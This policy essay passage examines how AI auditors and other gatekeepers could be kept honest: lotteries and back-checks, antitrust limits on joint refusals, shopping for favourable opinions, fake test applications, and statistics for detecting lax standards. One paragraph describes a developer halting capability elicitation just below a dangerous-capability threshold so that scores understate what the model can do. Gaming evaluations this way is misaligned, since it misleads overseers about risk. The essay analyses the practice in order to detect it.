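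Assignment would also spread confidential information more widely. If an auditor could stay with a developer for at most three years and could not return until the others had served, all four auditors would have seen that developer's confidential information by the tenth year. Each back-check would add more people who could leak it. Both teams could work on the developer's premises, which Illinois allows developers to require, but the checkers would still need to see the same evidence as the auditor.

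Auditors who get work regardless of how well they do it have little reason to improve. Giving more work to auditors whose results agree with the back-checks would help, but auditors might learn to run only the tests that the checkers run. The body could also reward an auditor for finding a serious flaw that nobody had thought to look for, if the checkers could confirm it.

Whoever controls the body could abuse it. The legal scholar William Bratton, whom Partnoy quotes, warned that delegation works only while the agency "successfully resists capture" by those it regulates. Developers might press for a lenient auditor, and politicians might want a harsh one for a company they dislike. A public lottery would make it harder for either group to influence the choice, and a levy set by law would protect the body's budget. The Senate's plan for credit ratings gave investors a majority on the board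 and made members withdraw from decisions about any company with which they were discussing a job. An AI equivalent could give the majority to customers and representatives of the public, though some customers would also want to protect products built on a developer's models.

Current AI audit laws in Illinois, California and the European Union contain only parts of this design. None routinely assigns auditors by lottery, pays them from a common pool or requires anyone to repeat a fixed share of their tests.

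Illinois could probably add back-checks more easily than the other parts, because developers could still choose their auditors. Its officials would need access to the evidence behind the redacted reports they receive. In the worked example, back-checks alone would make an auditor report a serious problem it had already found, but would not give it enough reason to look for one.

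## Whether rival gatekeepers may agree to refuse the same business

Lotteries and back-checks need a public body to run them. Rival gatekeepers could try to protect their standards without one by agreeing to turn away the same clients. A refused client would then have no rival to go to, as with a common minimum standard, so each gatekeeper would lose little by refusing.

The agreement would work only if nearly every rival joined. If four of five cloud providers kept to it, the fifth could take on every client they refused. Members would also be tempted to make secret exceptions for valuable clients, as members of price-fixing cartels often do.

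An agreement would also make a gatekeeper's mistakes harder to escape. In the earlier example, each judge passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If the five judges agreed that one refusal binds them all, an unsafe system's chance of approval would fall from 67% to 20%. But the agreement would also shut out one safe system in five, and the developers of those systems would have good reason to sue. Five independent judges would all reject a safe system only about once in 3,000 times.

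### Why safety is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone may usually refuse a client. An agreement among competitors to refuse one is called a joint refusal to deal, or a group boycott. Courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did more good than harm. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by examining the actual effect on competition.

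One of the closest precedents for a safety gatekeeper is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave approved models a seal, and gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without one. A manufacturer that had failed to get the seal alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott.

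In *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U.S.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected safety as an excuse for limiting price competition. The society had banned its members from submitting competitive bids, arguing that low bids would tempt engineers to cut corners and build dangerous structures. The Court answered that the Sherman Act does not let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Quinn (1980) explained to fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the ruling only stopped the society from prohibiting bids and did not force anyone to bid.

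An AI auditor could therefore refuse to work for less than an honest audit costs, but auditors could not safely agree on a minimum fee. This is a drawback because in Gujarat a low price was often a sign that the auditor had skipped the tests.

In 1986 the Court used reasoning similar to that in the engineers' case against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists said insurers might misjudge what treatment patients needed, but the Court was not persuaded. The ruling makes it harder for gatekeepers to argue that the engineers' case, which concerned prices, does not apply to an agreement about dangerous clients.

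Courts became more tolerant of some joint refusals after *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A cooperative that bought office supplies for retailers had expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates from the cooperative in its last year of membership (Supreme Court opinion, FindLaw). It argued that the expulsion was illegal per se. The Supreme Court disagreed. According to LSD.Law's summary, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co*, the Court held that the rule of reason applies unless the group has market power or controls something essential to competition.

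That exception is a serious problem for gatekeepers. Two small audit firms that agreed to refuse a developer might get the gentler test, but the developer could hire another firm. The largest cloud providers could stop the developer by making the same agreement, but their power to do so would make the agreement much more likely to be illegal.

### Ships that changed inspectors

Ship inspectors found a milder solution that did not require anyone to refuse a client. Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect vessels for compliance. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, but insurers and governments rely on its certificate, and a ship can hardly trade without one. When a society demanded expensive repairs, some owners moved the ship to another society that did not know about the problem or would overlook it, a practice the industry calls "class hopping".

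The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members certify more than 90% of the world's merchant tonnage. In the 1990s they agreed that when a ship changed societies, the old society had to tell the new one which inspections and repairs were overdue, and the new one had to make sure they were done. An owner could still switch for a lower price or better service, but could no longer avoid overdue repairs by switching.

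This works only if the old society has found the defect. In 1998 an ageing tanker, the *Erika*, moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. The ship broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later held RINA partly responsible. IACS tightened its transfer rules after the accident, and the European Union wrote similar requirements into law.

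The effect of the transfer rules on safety is unclear. Ships have been lost less often since the 1990s, but over the same period ports improved their inspections and governments phased out single-hull tankers. No study appears to have separated the effect of the transfer rules from the effects of these changes. An owner could also escape the agreement by moving to a society outside IACS, although insurers may charge more for such a ship.

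The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating IACS in January 2008, according to Lloyd's List (2009). The Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) said that IACS might have prevented rival societies from joining. The published concern was not about the transfer rules. A society outside IACS would find it hard to compete if customers wanted an IACS certificate and it could not help write the rules.

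IACS offered to change, and the Commission made its promises legally binding on October 14, 2009. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* sets them out:

- Any society that met published criteria could join, and an independent board would hear appeals from those that IACS rejected, suspended or expelled.
- Non-members could join the working groups that drafted technical rules, if they paid a fair share of the costs.
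- IACS would publish its rules and the technical reasoning behind them, and anyone could copy them into their own rules for free.
- Outside auditors would check members' quality systems, and non-members could ask for the same audit.

The Commission did not find that IACS had broken the law, and IACS did not admit that it had. According to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009), IACS welcomed the decision and maintained that its members' cooperation served maritime safety.

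IACS also kept its common minimum requirements, and members could still set stricter ones. Lloyd's List reported that three of the largest societies had announced a tougher regime of their own in about 2001, raising fears of a "super-IACS". A stricter inner group could improve safety, but it could also become another club that smaller rivals cannot join.

The ship case is encouraging for AI auditors who want a common standard, provided any competent rival can use it and help write it. The case does not settle whether auditors could agree to refuse a client, because the Commission was concerned with access.

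### The insurers' climate alliance

Insurers have less reason to be confident. In July 2021, eight large insurers and reinsurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance with United Nations support. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their insurance business to net zero by 2050. The alliance let each member decide which clients to insure, but critics feared that common targets would lead members to drop the same oil, gas and coal companies.

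Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, citing antitrust risks, and other founders followed. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general warned the members that their collective targets might be illegal and demanded documents. More than half of the roughly 30 members left that year. The alliance stopped requiring members to set targets and closed in April 2024.

No court had decided whether the alliance broke the law. The threat of litigation was enough to make members leave, because they had almost nothing to lose by leaving, while staying might have meant years in court. Several former members kept their own limits on insuring coal, which each could do individually. The attorneys general also disliked the climate policy itself, so an alliance against, say, AI-assisted bioterrorism might meet less political resistance, though the same law would apply to it.

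American insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, but it does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), several states accused insurers, reinsurers and the Insurance Services Office (ISO) of conspiring to narrow standard liability policies. Reinsurers had allegedly refused to back policies with broader terms, and the Supreme Court let some of the boycott claims proceed. Each insurer can choose to use ISO's optional AI exclusions, but an agreement among insurers not to offer cover without them would be much riskier legally.

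### The developers' slowdown and the waiver debate

The current antitrust fight over AI safety involves developers, so it applies to gatekeepers only by analogy. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the American government should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

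Six days after the essay appeared, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and news reports. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk.

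If courts accept that argument, companies will have a reason to keep quiet about legal doubts they ought to raise with regulators. But the public statements may not amount to an agreement, because several executives can support a slowdown without promising one another anything.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction for the engineers. Being free to slow down alone does not help much with the problem of competition, since a developer that does so may lose customers to the others. Senior employees at several AI companies complained in July of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

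American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, and he feared that the companies wanted to keep new competitors out. The same accusation appears in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. According to the article's summary, the companies had sought a broad exemption.

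The antitrust experts on a panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly oppose an exemption too. Their most common answer was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case as a reason for agencies not to trade competition for safety. At least one was willing to consider an exemption. The paper presents a selection of experts' views, not a survey of the profession.

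Guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, a weakness that the experts who prefer it may understate. The Justice Department can say in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge a plan, but a favourable letter would not have prevented the subscribers' case. Only Congress could reliably protect companies from such suits.

Gatekeepers would probably be in a worse position than the developers. The subscribers must show that a slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, whereas a developer cut off by every large cloud provider could easily show what it had lost. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft jointly refused to serve Anthropic, a court would ask whether they were protecting the public or removing a competitor.

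### What rivals can do without a boycott

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. But the legal boundaries are less clear than they used to be, because American regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The free-market group CEI complained about this when the regulators later asked for comments on possible new guidelines.

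Gatekeepers can write technical standards together, such as a common test of whether a model helps people make weapons. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, wants regulators to treat safety standards favourably if they remain open and do not discriminate. The Mercatus Center also asked for clearer guidance on safety testing. Auditors could share the test, but each would have to decide for itself what to do about a client that failed it, so a lenient auditor could accept a lower score.

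Companies that help write a standard can also shape it to their own advantage. In 1980 a maker of steel electrical conduit helped pack a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an American safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the manufacturer was not immune from antitrust liability. A large AI developer could push for a test that its own models pass easily but a competitor's do not.

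Gatekeepers could also share information about incidents. An article in Lawfare suggests modelling a new protection on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. A cloud provider might tell its rivals how a customer disguised an attempt to build malicious software, so that they could look for the same signs. The provider should not discuss prices or propose that they all drop the customer. But knowing about a danger does not give a provider more reason to refuse a profitable client.

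Gatekeepers can also ask clients about earlier refusals, as insurers often do on application forms. European notified bodies tell one another about approvals they have refused. Listed American companies must disclose certain disagreements with a departing auditor, and the new auditor must try to question the old one before accepting the job.

In the earlier example, where half of all systems are safe, one refusal raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 50% to 80%. The next auditor should therefore look harder, but shouldn't treat the refusal as proof, because one in five refused systems is safe. The client may also lie about a refusal, or withdraw its application before a verdict. A disclosure law could punish clients who lie, and would need to cover withdrawn applications too.

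None of these routes stops a gatekeeper from accepting a client that everyone else has refused. A government can, by setting a common minimum standard, as the European Union did when it put ship transfer rules into law. Rival gatekeepers are normally allowed to lobby together for such a law, and even the subscribers suing the AI companies do not object to those companies asking for regulation. But Ferguson's warning applies to gatekeepers too, since established auditors could ask for costly requirements that do more to keep out new competitors than to find dangerous systems.

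## Testing whether a gatekeeper's standards are slipping

A common minimum standard protects the public only while gatekeepers apply it. A gatekeeper that starts letting unsafe systems through is unlikely to disclose it, so outsiders need ways to detect it. The cheapest tests use records the gatekeeper already keeps, and the most expensive repeat its work.

### Refusals and near misses

The simplest measure to watch is a gatekeeper's rejection rate. Apple reviewed 9.1 million app submissions in 2025 and rejected 23.0% of them, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The rate in 2024 was 24.9%, based on figures in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. The drop could mean that reviewers relaxed slightly or that developers submitted better apps.

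The overall rejection rate also hides changes in the rejections that matter most for safety. In 2025, Apple cited a safety rule in only about 7% of its rejections. It cited a "performance" rule, which covers problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in 65%. If Apple had halved its safety rejections, the overall rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

A count of refusals is hard to interpret without the number of applications. Google kept 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of its Play Store in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024 (Google, 2025). The company attributes the fall to deterrence and to new checks that let developers fix problems before they submit an app. But less careful review would also lower the count, and investigators found 55 nudify apps in the store in January 2026.

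Auditors' refusals can be just as ambiguous. Newton and colleagues cite figures showing that American companies reported 629 serious weaknesses in their internal controls in the first year after the 2002 audit reforms, but only 141 in 2011. Companies had improved their controls, but inspectors found that in 15% of audits over a three-year period, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on those controls.

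Conditional approvals need a separate count, because a gatekeeper can avoid refusing a client by approving it on condition that it fixes the problem later. If refusals fall, conditional approvals rise, and few clients ever meet the conditions, standards have probably slipped.

When a gatekeeper reports numbers, outsiders can also check whether results bunch just inside the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard. Suppose 100 results fall in a narrow band around a limit. If they are honest, about half should pass, and the chance that 70 or more pass is less than one in 10,000.

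Bunching can be innocent, since some clients do just enough to comply. A dishonest gatekeeper can also avoid it by inventing numbers further inside the limit. AI developers can stay inside a limit without inventing a score. If a company treats 50% on a biological-weapons test as dangerous, it might stop trying to draw out the model's full abilities once the model scores 45%, so the result would understate what the model can do.

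### Clients who switch

Early American studies of opinion shopping compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first one from its new auditor. The new opinions were not generally more favourable, so researchers concluded that shopping was futile. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data to show what this comparison misses.

A failing company might have an 80% chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 60% chance if it switches. Switching cuts its risk by a quarter, but the company will probably still get a bad opinion, so shopping for a better one can seem to have failed. Looking only at the opinions companies get after switching also leaves out those that shop by staying with a lenient auditor.

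In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) tested whether American companies shopped for audit opinions from 1996 to 1998. Lennox used each company's finances and previous opinion to estimate how likely it was to receive a bad opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched, whichever it actually did. Companies are shopping if they tend to choose the option that makes a bad opinion less likely. The data covered 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals, and Lennox attributed 17% of the dismissals to shopping.

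A later study of about 3,560 financially distressed American companies used a similar approach and also compared the audit opinions with what later happened to the companies. Among the 142 that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the opinion shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). The auditors that most often accepted shoppers that had switched auditors also tended to do poorer work for their other clients. A gatekeeper that attracts many clients from stricter rivals therefore deserves a closer look.

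These studies can detect a pattern across many companies, but they cannot prove that a particular company shopped for a favorable opinion. A company might switch to an auditor that knows its industry better and rightly gives it a clean opinion. Results vary. Newton and colleagues found shopping for opinions on internal controls, but no clear sign of shopping to avoid warnings that a company might fail. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing partners. An earlier Chinese study had found shopping between partners too.

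None of these methods can detect a client that sounds out several gatekeepers before hiring one. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies approve medical devices. UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012) reports that British MPs wanted a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to any notified body. A similar register for AI audits would show how many auditors a developer had consulted.

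### Comparing verdicts with what happened later

The MPs were responding partly to the failure of metal-on-metal hip implants. In August 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled two models worldwide, after a registry of joint replacements in England and Wales showed that many patients had needed a second operation. The registry could show this because it recorded implants that worked as well as those that failed.

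Without that total, a rising number of incidents can mislead. Reports of suspected medical device injuries and malfunctions almost tripled in Germany in nine years, according to ICIJ's *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, an investigation by an international group of journalists. But nobody could tell whether devices had become more dangerous, because regulators did not know how many were in use. Several countries said manufacturers had become better at reporting problems.

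Illinois's AI law will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Officials could compare these reports with auditors' verdicts, but they should not simply rank auditors by how many incidents their clients report, because a careful developer may report more incidents by looking harder for them.

An independent price can give an earlier warning that standards are slipping, as bond yields can for credit ratings. If insurers started charging a developer much more while its auditor's opinion stayed the same, the discrepancy would be worth investigating. But an insurer that relied on the audit would repeat any mistake the auditor made, and cyber insurers have often set prices without using much outside evidence about their clients' security.

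### The fake hip

In a test application, the tester submits a product with a known defect to see whether the gatekeeper notices. This checks the gatekeeper's standards without waiting for something to go wrong.

In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* tried this on Europe's notified bodies. Their reporters posed as a manufacturer of an imaginary hip implant, the Changi TMH, modelled on one that had been recalled for safety reasons. They prepared a glossy dossier in which they admitted that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

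The reporters approached 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates. A certificate cost between €2,750 and €50,000. Some bodies were willing to skip crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at a Czech body said the body was on the manufacturer's side rather than the patients'.

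The reporters eventually submitted the dossier to one body, EVPU in Slovakia. In *Undercover action*, the BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012), wrote that EVPU was happy with the design and said it would approve the hip subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. Those checks might have revealed that the company was fictitious, but EVPU had already accepted the defective design.

This is strong evidence about EVPU and weaker evidence about the other 13, which never assessed a full application. In *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources objected that Hungarian bodies had not issued a certificate, signed a contract or even made an offer, because they had too little data about the device. A salesperson may promise an easy approval that the technical staff would later refuse, but those promises still show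 what the bodies thought would attract clients.

The investigation had some effect. Team-NB, the trade association for notified bodies, made its voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members, according to its *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015). Britain's health secretary promised to fix the weakness, and the number of notified bodies working under the old rules fell from 75 to 58 over several years, as *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports.

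An earlier BMJ experiment is a better model for measuring how often gatekeepers fail. For a randomised trial published in 1998, the journal inserted errors into a research paper and sent hundreds of copies for review, without telling the reviewers it was a fake. Giving many judges the same flawed case shows how often they miss each error. A tester should also include sound cases, because a gatekeeper that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

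### Fake clients for AI gatekeepers

Similar tests could work for AI, though they would look quite different for each gatekeeper.

| Gatekeeper | What the tester submits | What a careful gatekeeper does | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | A photo editor with an undressing tool that the tester can switch on after approval, plus a harmless twin | Finds the tool during review or a later recheck | Whether the store would remove a popular app |
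| Cloud provider | An order for thousands of chips, split between accounts that share a hidden owner | Links the accounts, traces the owner and asks what the chips are for | Whether the provider would refuse its largest customer |
| Auditor | A file of evidence with planted faults, such as altered test logs | Finds the faults and refuses a clean opinion | Whether the auditor would do the same to a client it feared losing |

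A test of an auditor would be the hardest to disguise, because nobody could invent a convincing frontier developer. A regulator could instead require every auditor to assess the same file as a condition of renewing its registration. The auditors would know it was a test and probably take extra care, so a failure would be more informative than a pass. Alternatively, a real developer could plant a fault in its own evidence with the regulator's approval, as long as it did not warn the auditor.

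Testers would also have to avoid causing harm. They should withdraw the app before the public can download it, use no pictures of real people, and cancel the chip order before running anything. App stores expel developers who deceive reviewers, so outside testers would probably need legal protection. The BMJ had its ethics committee approve both the fake paper and the fake hip.

### How many back-checks are enough

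Back-checks cost the most but provide the most direct evidence. If a share f of results are false passes, and a back-check always detects a false pass, the chance that n random back-checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of false passes | 7 checks | 20 checks | 59 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 30% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
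| 29%, as in Gujarat | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 9 |

A small programme can therefore expose a badly corrupted system but may easily miss a moderately careless one. Finding no false passes in 20 checks would rule out only a false-pass rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 5%, 59 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass, but 119 would be needed if each check had only a 50% chance of revealing a false pass when there was one.

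Showing that standards have slipped takes many more checks, because a single false pass does not show whether the rate of false passes has changed. Suppose that rate doubled from 5% to 10% in a year. A regulator would need about 435 checks in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. An app store could easily manage that many.

### When there are only a few audits

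Frontier AI audits will be far too rare for this. If Illinois's law covered the seven developers that Brundage and colleagues list, it would produce seven audits a year. At the 5% rate of false passes, repeating all seven audits would have a 30% chance of finding one. Reaching 59 audits would take more than eight years.

Checkers could get more evidence from each audit by repeating individual tests. If each of the year's seven audits contained 50 tests, checkers would have 350 to choose from. But an audit team may make the same mistake throughout its work, so 59 tests drawn from seven audits would provide less evidence than 59 separate audits.

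Waiting for disasters would be even less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year if its auditor is careful and a 2% chance if its auditor is careless. With seven developers, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 49% if all the auditors were careful and 24% if all were careless. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the auditors were careful.

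The standards that companies are audited against will also change between audits. Illinois developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, so an auditor might find a company compliant in both 2028 and 2029 even though the company had weakened its own rules in between. To distinguish a more lenient auditor from a weaker framework, the regulator could ask the auditor to reassess an old file under the old framework, with the names removed and the file mixed in with others. If the auditor now accepted evidence it had once rejected, a change in the framework could not explain the difference.

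Double assessment can work with even one developer. Two auditors examine the same version of the same system against the same standard, without seeing each other's findings. Comparing their lists of problems is much more informative than comparing their verdicts. Suppose one auditor finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 10 problems, so it probably finds about 60% of all problems. That suggests a total of about 20, of which 16 are on at least one list and about 4 are on neither.

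This estimate assumes that the auditors find problems independently. If both spot the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, the true total will be higher than the estimate. Two auditors may also agree because they are both lenient. When they disagree, someone has to decide who is right. With so few specialists, a regulator might have to limit double assessment to the most dangerous capabilities.

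Publishing the full record of an audit would let outsiders judge the auditor's reasoning even if they had no other audit to compare it with. The record should include what the auditor asked to see and was refused, which findings the developer disputed, and what changed between the draft and the final report. If an auditor recommended the same repair three years running and gave a favourable opinion each time, readers could see the problem without statistics. The record could mislead them if auditors began settling disputes by phone, so a year with no recorded disagreements should offer little reassurance.

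Part of this record should appear in the redacted reports that Illinois developers must publish, because auditors will have to identify material deviations and recommend improvements. Wilson Sonsini's summary of the law mentions no duty to publish drafts or findings that the auditor dropped after the developer objected. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so investigators could consult it after an incident, but they would also need the drafts to learn what the auditor had originally wanted to say.
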